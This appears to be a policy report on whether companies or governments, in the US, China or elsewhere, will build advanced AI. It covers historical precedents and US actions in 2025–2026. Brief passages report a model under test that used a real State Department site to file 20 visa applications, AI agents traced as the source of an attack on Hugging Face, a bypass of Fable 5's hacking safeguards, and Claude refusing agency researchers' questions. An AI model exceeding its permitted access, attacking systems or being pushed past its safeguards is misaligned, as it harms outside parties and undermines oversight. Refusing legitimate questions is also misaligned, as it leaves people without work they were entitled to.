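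China therefore needs more advanced chips of its own. Its factories are producing more AI chips, but Heffernan judges that the country is catching up more slowly in leading-edge chips than in models or electricity. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and export rules stop it from selling them to China. Until Chinese engineers can replace those machines, or find a cheap way to work without them, more spending will mostly produce older chips.

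### What could change by 2027, 2035 and 2045

If China was six to nine months behind at the end of November 2026, catching up by the end of 2027 would require 19 to 22 months of progress in 13 months, or 1.5 to 1.7 times the American pace. To catch up by the end of 2035, it would have to be only 6–8% faster on average, and by 2045 only 3–4%. If advanced AI arrives early, China would therefore need theft, a sudden breakthrough or an American pause to catch up. If it arrives late, a modest but lasting advantage in any important input could be enough.

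Electricity is the most likely source of such an advantage. Heffernan says China is building power infrastructure for data centres especially quickly. Abundant power would make inefficient chips less of a problem. Chips that need twice as much electricity for the same work are still useful where power is cheap, provided factories can make enough of them. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country, which would help if an intelligence explosion depended on building factories quickly.

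Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that claims of a Chinese advantage often mistake resources for useful capabilities and ambitions for achievements. Many of the supposed advantages, Qian argues, aren't critical to frontier progress. This objection seems right if advanced AI arrives in 2027, because spare power stations can't train a model without chips. It is weaker if advanced AI arrives in 2045, because China would have had almost two decades to turn its resources into chips.

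Talent may shift sooner than chipmaking, because an experienced researcher can move to another country in months, while a chip industry takes many years to build. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them are now staying there to work. But China's companies have less money to pay and equip them. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give their best models away.

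The American lead would also grow if copying became harder. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the current pressures on Chinese developers. If the crackdown works, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027. If the gap stays the same despite the crackdown, Chinese research is probably stronger than the Institute for Progress assumed in its figures.

### What other countries could achieve

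No developer controlled from any other country has come close to the leaders. Falcon-40B, from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, scored about 104 in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126. In May 2025, the French company Mistral was roughly eight months behind the leaders with Mistral Medium 3. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, but its parent company is American.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that small and middle-sized countries can realistically control how they run and use AI, even if they don't train frontier models. They recommend that these countries keep open-weight models as a backup, pool their resources with neighbours and negotiate guaranteed access to foreign systems. Access can disappear quickly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly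 tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

If advanced AI arrived later, a group of countries would have more time to set up a joint project, but with frontier training costs rising, a project on a fixed budget would fall further behind each year. Their best chance would come after spending in the United States and China levelled off. Some countries could also influence who wins without building a model, as Taiwan and the Netherlands already do through the chip industry.

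### The limits of a short record

The index begins in 2023, so all of its data comes from a single investment boom. No leading developer has yet had to survive a crash, and no government has built a frontier model of its own, so the data can't show how a crash or a government model would change the ranking.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, a major change of method. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later, but the established companies kept first place. This fits Alexander's expectation that large laboratories would quickly adopt a new approach. However, reasoning models still build on transformers, and a replacement for the transformer might favour different organisations.

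The gap between the United States and China has changed too erratically to extrapolate. It was 14 months in May 2024, more than eight at the end of 2025 and about five in May 2026, and by November it may have been widening again. A single release can change it by several months. The wait until 2035 is more than twice as long as the record of the gap, and the wait until 2045 is nearly five times as long.

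## Who built earlier major technologies

AI's history is too short to show how often states lead the development of a major technology. Older technologies offer a longer record, but the answer depends heavily on which ones are compared with AI. In one dataset, the US government led 78% of very expensive projects but only 23% of past AI projects. The dates of earlier projects also show that the government often took years to act on a warning. If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, the government will have little more than a year.

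### Thirty-five American innovations

The dataset comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 innovations developed in the United States and showed them to the participants in their forecasting workshop. They sorted the innovations into five reference classes, sets of past cases similar enough to a new one to help estimate how likely an outcome is.

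| Reference class | Which cases it includes | Share led by the US government | Why advanced AI might be similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies with many uses and effects across the economy | 40% | It will affect many industries |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Technologies that a serious field was explicitly trying to build | 63% | It is difficult, and the payoff is uncertain |
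| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | Companies and armed forces both want it |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US output | 78% | It may need vast sums of money |
| Past AI systems | Historically significant US models with over 1,000 citations | 23% | Later AI may come from the same kinds of developer |

For the first three classes, they used lists that other researchers had published for other purposes, so they had less room to pick cases that suited a conclusion. The megaprojects came from a database by the writer Brian Potter, and the AI systems from Epoch AI's list of notable models. They then removed technologies that other countries developed or helped develop, including electricity, the railway, antibiotics and the Human Genome Project.

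A case counted as government-led only if the government controlled development and possessed the result, the same two conditions used for AI projects. In most such cases, the government either coordinated a consortium of laboratories or hired a private contractor. It never took over a company's project midway and finished the work itself. The class averages suggest that military or intelligence agencies controlled about 77% of the government-led projects.

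The plain average of the five shares is 52%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney instead used a linear regression to estimate how much belonging to each class raises or lowers the chance of government leadership. They then added up the effects for a technology that belongs to all five classes, as advanced AI might. In a made-up example, suppose the government leads half of all innovations, high cost adds 25 percentage points and a large civilian market subtracts 10. An expensive technology with a large civilian market would then have a 65% chance of being government-led.

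If all five classes count equally, the regression gives 59%, with a 90% confidence interval of 21 to 88%. The interval is wide because 35 cases are too few to estimate five separate effects precisely.

### Megaproject or another AI model?

Anderson-Samways and Delaney let each forecaster decide how much weight to give each class. A forecaster who sees advanced AI mainly as a megaproject should start near 78%, and one who sees it mainly as a continuation of past AI should start near 23%. The average of the two is about 50%.

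Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between these two classes, even though both samples are small. The simplest fractions that match the shares are seven out of nine for megaprojects and three out of thirteen for AI systems. If those are the true counts, and any share was equally likely beforehand, the 90% intervals are 49–91% for megaprojects and 10–47% for AI systems. These intervals don't overlap, but recoding a single megaproject would be enough to make them overlap.

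The government probably built such a high share of megaprojects because it had more money than any company. That is no longer a good reason to expect it to lead in AI, because private companies are paying for AI and employ most of the people who can build it. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $27 billion in today's dollars and that of putting a person on the Moon at $318 billion, both paid by the government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend far more than 0.1% of US output (about $30 billion) in 2026.

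Past AI systems are therefore a better comparison than megaprojects for an arrival in 2027. Megaprojects would become more relevant if costs outgrew what companies could finance, or if a crash cut off private investment. An arrival in 2035 or 2045 leaves much more time for either to happen.

### A lower estimate from similar cases

An earlier study by Woehlke estimated how often the US government had controlled important innovations, as a starting point for forecasting whether it would control the first artificial general intelligence. Woehlke defined control as the ability to take at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Joint projects could therefore count, but ordinary regulation could not. By this standard the government controlled the equivalent of 7.7 out of 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023, or 28%. (The fractions arise partly because some technologies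 had several developers.)

Woehlke's cases aren't an independent check on the newer dataset, because Anderson-Samways had compiled them and supplied almost all the judgements about who controlled each one. The cases covered only general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use technologies, but the absence of megaprojects doesn't explain the lower result, because the average share for those three classes in the newer dataset is 53%.

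Much of the difference probably comes from geography. Woehlke kept technologies that were partly or wholly foreign, which the US government was less likely to control, while the newer dataset assumes the technology comes from the United States. The two figures may therefore be closer than they look. If advanced AI had a 70% chance of coming from the United States, and the US government had a 59% chance of leading the project in that case, the overall chance of a project led by the US government would be 41%. That chance would be lower still if AI arrived late and China were a stronger contender by then.

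Woehlke also found that the government controlled 35% of innovations made during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% of those made in other years. For projects that would cost over a billion dollars at today's scale, the share was 38%, compared with 24% for cheaper ones. There is little evidence for either difference. If the wartime rate had also applied in peacetime, the government would have controlled about four of the twelve peacetime innovations instead of roughly two. The difference between expensive and cheaper projects amounts to about one case. Giving expensive projects three times as much weight raises the overall estimate only from 28% to 31%.

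One reader objected to how Woehlke had classified the technologies. Woehlke had counted the aeroplane as free of government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. Woehlke had done the same with the human genome, although the government had started the project and paid for much of it. The list also mixed broad fields, such as nanotechnology, with single experiments on viruses. Woehlke replied that the Wright brothers, who invented the aeroplane, had no government affiliation. The reader answered that by this logic AI could never come under government control, because academics had invented neural networks decades earlier.

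Woehlke defended mixing stages in the dataset as a reasonable approximation, because nobody knows which stage will be decisive for AI. It could be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. The reader's objection is still reasonable for today's AI, which is well past its invention. The B-29 bomber may be a better comparison than the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Private inventors had created the aeroplane decades earlier, but the government ordered the B-29 from Boeing, and the programme cost more than the Manhattan Project. If advanced AI needs a new invention, which is more plausible after a long delay, the Wright brothers' aeroplane becomes a relevant comparison again.

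### How long governments took

The Manhattan Project is an example of how quickly a government can move, which neither dataset shows. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 to warn him that uranium research might lead to powerful bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Timeline*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Alexander Sachs, an informal adviser, discussed the letter with Roosevelt more than two months later, on 11 October. The Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Its Hanford reactor first sustained a chain reaction in September 1944 and reached full plutonium production in February 1945, and the first test bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, according to the National Park Service.

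The warning for Apollo was Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. President Kennedy asked Congress to support a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines, was much faster. Authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The US government announced the operation on 15 May 2020, and on 18 December regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine, which the government had helped to fund.

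The table shows the latest date an AI project could start and still finish by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045 if it took as long as each of these projects.

| Project | Warning to launch | Launch to result | Latest launch for 2027 | Latest launch for 2035 | Latest launch for 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 36 months | 35 months | January 2025 | January 2033 | January 2043 |
| Apollo | 44 months | 98 months | October 2019 | October 2027 | October 2037 |
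| Operation Warp Speed | 4.5 months | 7 months | May 2027 | May 2035 | May 2045 |

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, only a project as quick as Operation Warp Speed could still be in time. But that operation started from work already well advanced. Moderna and government scientists had designed the vaccine in January 2020, and the first volunteer received it in March, two months before the operation began. The government paid for trials, factories and doses, while companies did most of the development. The operation probably wouldn't count as government-led under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition, because the government did not decide when the companies started and stopped.

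Operation Warp Speed may be the most realistic model if advanced AI arrives early, since an AI project could also start with what companies have already built. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, recommends this approach partly because the companies lack experience in counterespionage and will need the government's help.

The Manhattan Project had a head start as well. Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, started and ran the wider wartime research effort, which included atomic fission and dozens of other programmes. Counting only the 35 months after the Army took over therefore leaves out important earlier work. A new AI project that refused to use the companies' models and staff would have no such base.

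AI's equivalent of Einstein's letter may have come in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence. If so, a government moving at the original Manhattan Project's pace would launch its project in November 2027 and finish in October 2030. At Apollo's pace, it would launch in July 2028 and finish in September 2036. Both projects would finish too late if advanced AI arrived early. If it arrived in 2035, the faster project would be ready about five years ahead, and the slower one would narrowly miss it.

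However, written warnings alone weren't enough to start the earlier projects. By August 1942 the United States was at war. Before Kennedy's speech the Soviet Union had put the first man into space, and by May 2020 the pandemic had killed tens of thousands of Americans. AI that speeds up research inside a company might cause no comparable public shock. In that case governments would have less time to act than the years until the arrival date suggest, because they wouldn't start until they were convinced.

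According to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a crash programme also needs a clear path to its goal, which the paper compares to an aircraft's runway. The paper considers how to tell when enormous spending on AI would be enough to reach the goal. It notes that the Human Genome Project took 13 years and cost the equivalent of only $400 million a year. Leaders who understood the stakes in AI might spend on the scale of the atomic bomb project instead, but only once the path was clear. If the missing idea turns up in 2044, a government could have no more time to react than if it had turned up in 2027.

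### Technologies that governments left in private hands

Some militarily important technologies never led to a Manhattan Project. Making tanks and missiles requires electricity, for example, but American companies developed most of the country's supply themselves and still own most of it. The government is one customer among many. It can keep the plans for a stealth bomber secret while buying the electricity, steel and many of the parts from ordinary suppliers, because the sensitive knowledge is in the last few steps of production. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees most of the supply chain and is the only buyer.

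If AI is like electricity, the government can buy models from companies and add its own secret data, tools and instructions. It does not need to build the models itself, even if its armed forces depend heavily on them.

The comparison does not hold if the hard part of building AI comes earlier. A small team can often adapt a finished model to a new task within months, so an enemy that stole a frontier model's parameters would have little left to do. The trained model would resemble enriched uranium, the part of a bomb that is hardest to make and most important to guard. This is a good reason for the government to demand better security, but it could do so without deciding when training starts and stops.

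How quickly AI becomes alarming also matters. If AI systems took over many ordinary jobs several years before they could do AI research, governments would see the economic effects and could take control of the largest computing clusters in the meantime. If the first system to alarm governments could already do AI research, they might be too late, because too many groups would have the necessary chips and knowledge. A late arrival gives more opportunity for the first sequence but doesn't guarantee it.

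Private companies developed and manufactured microchips, but according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, the Apollo programme and the Minuteman missile programme used more than 95% of all chips made in 1965. The government influenced the industry by being nearly its only customer. The government would struggle to influence AI in the same way, because AI companies already have far larger commercial markets. New technology now often passes from civilian industry to the armed forces, the reverse of what happened in the early Cold War.

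### Do the old cases still apply?

Both datasets consist mainly of technologies that worked. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) is a history of the programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993 to build intelligent machines. The programme cost about a billion dollars and didn't achieve its most ambitious aims. The US government also paid for most of the work on a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, before Congress cancelled it in 1971.

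Leaving out failures does little to distort the shares, which measure who led a project given that somebody in the United States succeeded. Anderson-Samways and Delaney wanted to know the same thing about AI. The omission distorts the comparison of dates more, because the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed are famous for having succeeded, and a typical government project would probably take longer or never finish.

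A workshop participant objected that governments have led fewer projects since the Cold War. Woehlke found a peak around 1945 but otherwise no clear decline. However, each point on the graph covered only three innovations, so Woehlke could easily have missed a real decline. The usual reply to the objection is that rivalry with China could bring back Cold War conditions. Woehlke's rough calculation supports that reply only modestly, since the chance of US government control was 30% in a scenario with a new cold war and 20% in a peaceful one.

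The objection that companies already lead in AI is harder to answer. Governments have often paid for technologies before there was a market for them. Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) recounts how the US Army backed ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1943, when no private company would have taken the risk. The National Academies describe how computing advances from SAGE, an air-defence system, spread quickly through the young computer industry, and how the internet grew out of ARPANET, a network built with military research money. In each case industry followed the government. In AI, companies moved first, so the government would have to overtake them or take charge of them.

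Past governments took charge of existing industries mostly by hiring or coordinating companies, so a government could still lead an AI project even if private companies are ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a fully state-run project very unlikely because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the government's limited capacity. It adds that the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which is far less power than running a company. It proposes a partnership between the US government, American companies and allied countries, who would share the costs. Such a partnership might count as government-led, depending on its terms, but several governments and companies would have to agree on those terms, which would be difficult before the end of 2027.

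A late arrival could also bring back the conditions in which governments used to lead. If investors had lost confidence in AI and the remaining problem was scientific, with no obvious product, companies might not want to pay for the work. A government that did pay would be in much the same position as the US Army when it was funding the Manhattan Project in 1943.

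## What governments did in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had bought AI models, arranged to review new ones before release, cut off foreigners' access to two models and discussed owning shares in AI developers. None of its known actions meets the definition of a US-government-led project, because it had not directed the development of a frontier model and taken possession of the result. The actions are still useful evidence about timing, since the government used existing powers within days but needed months to create new arrangements, even voluntary ones.

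### Six degrees of control

The table orders the ways a government can involve itself in AI development, from the least control to the most.

| Role | What the government controls | Main US example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | What it buys and from whom | Defense Department contracts with AI companies | Several companies supply the Department, which may exclude Anthropic |
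| Voluntary reviewer | Only what companies agree to | Order of 2 June, accord of 29 September | Companies have accepted deadlines for audits |
| Regulator | Rules for all developers | Compulsory incident reporting | Under discussion |
| Shareholder | A share of the profits, perhaps votes | Talks about public stakes | No stake in a frontier developer publicly known |
| Compelling authority | Particular decisions of a particular company | Export controls on two Claude models | Lifted on 30 June |
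| Project leader | When development starts and stops, and the finished model | None at the frontier | The Genesis Mission comes closest in form |

The order is approximate, because an official who can forbid a company to supply its models has more say over them than a government that owns 5% of the company. Soft nationalisation is when a government gradually gains control over private AI companies without taking ownership. It can do this through contracts, reviews, rules and orders, none of which looks like a takeover by itself.

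### A customer with little leverage

Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* traces a dispute that began over a contract. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked the Department to agree not to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

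On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive until the end of the week to comply, according to the Brookings Institution's *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*. The Department also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. When the deadline came, the administration used other powers instead. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, an attempt to take away its other customers as well as the government's own business.

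The courts allowed part of this. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the instruction to contractors, finding that the Department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, on the court's reading, the Department can use this law if it reasonably fears the product might fail it, even if the supplier has no hostile intentions. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk in the meantime.

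Anthropic remained at the frontier despite this. Its annualised revenue was $14 billion in February and passed $47 billion in May, so the Defense Department contract was worth at most 1.4% of a year's revenue at the start of the dispute and 0.4% three months later. The government could steer the chip industry in 1965 because it bought most of the chips, but its AI purchases in 2026 were too small to decide which company led. It could still choose among AI companies, and by 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six others for classified systems.

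### Reviews that companies may refuse

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review in which companies give officials up to 30 days to examine their strongest models before launch. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Trump had planned to sign a similar order with a 90-day window on 21 May. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that the wait would slow American companies in their competition with China. A leading model typically holds first place for about seven weeks, so a 90-day review would often have lasted longer than the model's lead.

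The accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have signed it. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) lists its four parts: controls to monitor models during training, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to oversee the team. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

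The companies did not set deadlines until 3 December, when they met officials again. They agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may discover that a company is close to automating its research, but these commitments don't let the government stop a training run or obtain the model.

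### Rules still in preparation

Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", but for now the task force mostly writes recommendations. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to advise the president and is considering compulsory incident reporting. According to Hindustan Times, its report will also cover standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Two Democratic members of Congress doubted that a task force could provide enforceable protection.

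In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice form, had found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. The Force responded at once with one demand, that developers disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force also gave Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, the Force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. That would give the government more information about companies but less power to punish them, which may be worthwhile because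 the government often learns of problems late.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's purpose as coordinating investigations and protecting American AI from misuse, particularly by foreign states. It enforces the law and has no role in building models.

California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom published an expert panel's proposals on 18 November. Under the proposals, state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. They would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development,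 and the state could limit that use. These last two proposals most directly affect who builds transformative AI, because a company could otherwise automate its research without anyone outside noticing. The proposals are not yet law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

### Talks about ownership

Trump told reporters in June that his team would look into giving the public a stake in AI companies, and Buntz cites reports that officials had already held preliminary talks with some of the companies. In July, OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. Holdings on that scale could let the government choose directors, whereas a 5% stake would mainly bring in money.

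The Trump administration has made 43 deals for shares in companies, or for rights to acquire them, since Trump's second term began, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest chip deal gave the government 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Analysts say the legal authority behind many of the deals is untested. Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund differs from these deals because the company would own the fund and no public official would get a vote.

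### The order that switched off Claude Fable 5

The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026 lasted 18 days. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order covering only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic decided to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans.

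Officials worried that somebody had found a way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could do the same. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Only the company's account is detailed, so it is hard to judge whether the concern was serious. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that users began to regain access the next day.

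National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. The move showed that the government could take a leading product off the market without a new law. But Anthropic kept the model and could continue training the next one. Carrying out the Defense Production Act threat would also have fallen short of a government-led project. If the Department had forced Anthropic to drop its two limits, it would have gained wider use of a model that a private company had already decided to build.

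### The Genesis Mission

The government is in charge of one programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and building AI agents that automate research. The government decides what to build and can keep the results, so the programme resembles a government-led project in form.

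The programme lacks a frontier model. It is meant to speed up fields such as energy and materials science, and it gets much of its AI from private companies. A system that only found better battery materials would not be AIR-10. Still, the programme gives the Department the staff, data and working relationships that a larger project would need. It could grow into a serious candidate to build AIR-10 by 2035, but it could hardly do so by the end of 2027 without the companies' models.

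### How quickly Washington responded

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems that OpenAI later traced to its own AI agents. The accord came 75 days after the disclosure. The table lists the accord and later steps alongside the capability growth that Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year would imply.

| Step | Days after the disclosure | Expected rise in the best score |
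|---|---|---|
| Accord signed, 29 September | 75 | 2.9 points |
| Super Intelligence Force created, 4 October | 80 | 3.1 points |
| Companies' deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December | 168 | 6.4 points |
| Force's report due, about 1 February 2027 | 200 | 7.7 points |

(The last date assumes that the 120 days began on 4 October. The scores are projections from the trend and not measurements.)

A model usually holds first place for seven weeks, so about four models could hold it in succession over two hundred days. A developer seven months behind the leaders in July would nearly have reached their July level by the time the Force reported. Officials would then still have to turn the Force's recommendations into rules.

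Governments acted much faster when they used existing powers. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, and Hegseth's ultimatum also ran for three days. The courts took longer to settle whether such actions were lawful. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designations on 9 March and won a temporary block in one case after 17 days, but the judge's final ruling came after 171 days and the appeals court's decision in the other case after 200. If advanced AI arrived early, a government could issue an order and benefit from it for months before the courts finished deciding whether it was lawful.

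The accord came 75 days after the attack, but the attack may not have caused it. Trump had signed the June order and talked about public stakes before the attack. In September Amodei called for companies to slow down, and an AP-NORC poll that The National reported in October found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Any of these could have brought the companies to the White House. If the accord would have happened anyway, the government reacted to the attack even more weakly than the dates suggest. The evidence of cause is better for compulsory reporting, because Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering it.

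Government control did not grow steadily over the year. The review window shrank from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Department withdrew its export controls. Anyone who expects soft nationalisation to continue every year until 2035 has to explain these reversals.

### Other governments

China combines regulation with public investment. Companies must pass security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public there, and state guidance funds own stakes in many firms. The Chinese government could probably take direct charge of an AI project with fewer legal obstacles than the US government would face. The European Union relies on regulation, and its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. This gives the EU influence over products sold in Europe but does not give it a model of its own.

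India mainly subsidises computing for domestic developers, a policy that would need many years to produce a frontier company. The Gulf states buy shares in AI companies. The National reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. Abu Dhabi has also led its own project, the Falcon models, through a government-owned institute. Only China's methods seem likely to produce a state-led contender by 2035. The European and Gulf approaches offer governments some say over an advanced AI system, or a financial return from it, even if it arrives in 2027 and someone else builds it.

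### Does more time mean more control?

The argument that the arrival date affects who builds advanced AI rests on how slowly governments learn and legislate. The Super Intelligence Force spent its first weeks deciding how companies should report incidents, which a government would want to settle long before it tried to direct a training run. Getting legal authority also takes years. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Congress elected in November 2026 to be more willing to regulate AI, with Democrats holding 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

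That obstacle applies only if advanced AI arrives early, because Americans will elect a president twice more by the end of 2035 and five times by the end of 2045. Some measures could also pass sooner. Wiblin thinks both parties might support a law requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. Such a law would let the government delay a training run, which is one of the things a project leader does, but it would not give the government the finished model.

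People who expect government control to come early emphasize the role of shocks. In their view, gradual progress gives politicians reasons to wait, but a catastrophe caused by AI, or proof that China was about to win, might bring emergency measures within days. The events of 2026 only partly support this. The Fable 5 order shows that officials will act fast on a narrow danger if they already have the power. The Hugging Face attack was a much more public alarm, but eleven weeks later the main result was a voluntary accord. A shock would probably have to be considerably worse to make the government take over a project. Such a shock may also be more likely if capabilities rise quickly, in which case an early arrival would increase both the pressure to intervene and the difficulty of doing it well.

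Automated research could make it easier for a government to seize a frontier developer. At present the government would need the developer's researchers, and many of them might resign. Once an AI system could do their work, the government might need little more than the model, the chips and a small technical staff. Because this automation arrives only with AIR-10, it can help a state that takes over a developer after that point, but it can't help the state build the first AIR-10. It would matter most for later milestones such as superintelligence.

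An official who replaced a thousand researchers with copies of an AI model would still depend on whoever had shaped the model's behaviour, unless the government had the skill to retrain it. In the supply-chain case, the Defense Department gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The appeals court also took into account that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send out changes to it.

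### For and against public control

One argument for public control is that if a private company loses control of its AI or lets a rival steal it, people who never agreed to the risk suffer the consequences. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is already stealing American models, and so has fuller access to them than the US government does. A state can bring in counterintelligence officers, slow down without shareholders complaining, and supervise more independently than an auditor the company pays. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing organisation METR, told California legislators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Another argument is that public control is more democratic, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company who decides what the army may do with its software.

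Opponents cite the same dispute. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, that could help a government escape the control of voters. When the company objected publicly, the government punished it, and the California judge found this was unconstitutional retaliation. A government that already commands the army and police would become far more powerful if it also held the only transformative AI. Private ownership at least leaves several organisations able to refuse the government's demands.

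Other objections are more practical. Harris and Cho say federal action against a company could discourage innovation. If a government owns part of a company it regulates, it profits from regulating lightly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, expects foreigners to distrust any American AI company partly owned by the US government, much as Americans distrust Huawei. Customers abroad might then turn to a developer such as Mistral, which would help another country's industry.

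Much of the disagreement is about whether a careless company or an abusive state is more likely. That depends on what limits exist on the state when it takes control, and those take time to build. If advanced AI arrives in 2035, Congress could spend several years beforehand writing rules on who may use a government system and how courts would supervise it. A government takeover in 2027 would rely on laws written for other purposes, like the ones the two courts read so differently. An early arrival therefore weakens the case for a full public project, but better security, compulsory reporting and independent audits would be worth having whenever AI arrives.

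### Bostrom's corporate alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar conclusion about early arrival. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop advanced AI under rules set by a government, with shares on sale to investors worldwide. He thinks this model is far from ideal but more attractive in several respects than a Manhattan Project for AI or a joint international body, especially if advanced AI is likely to arrive soon.

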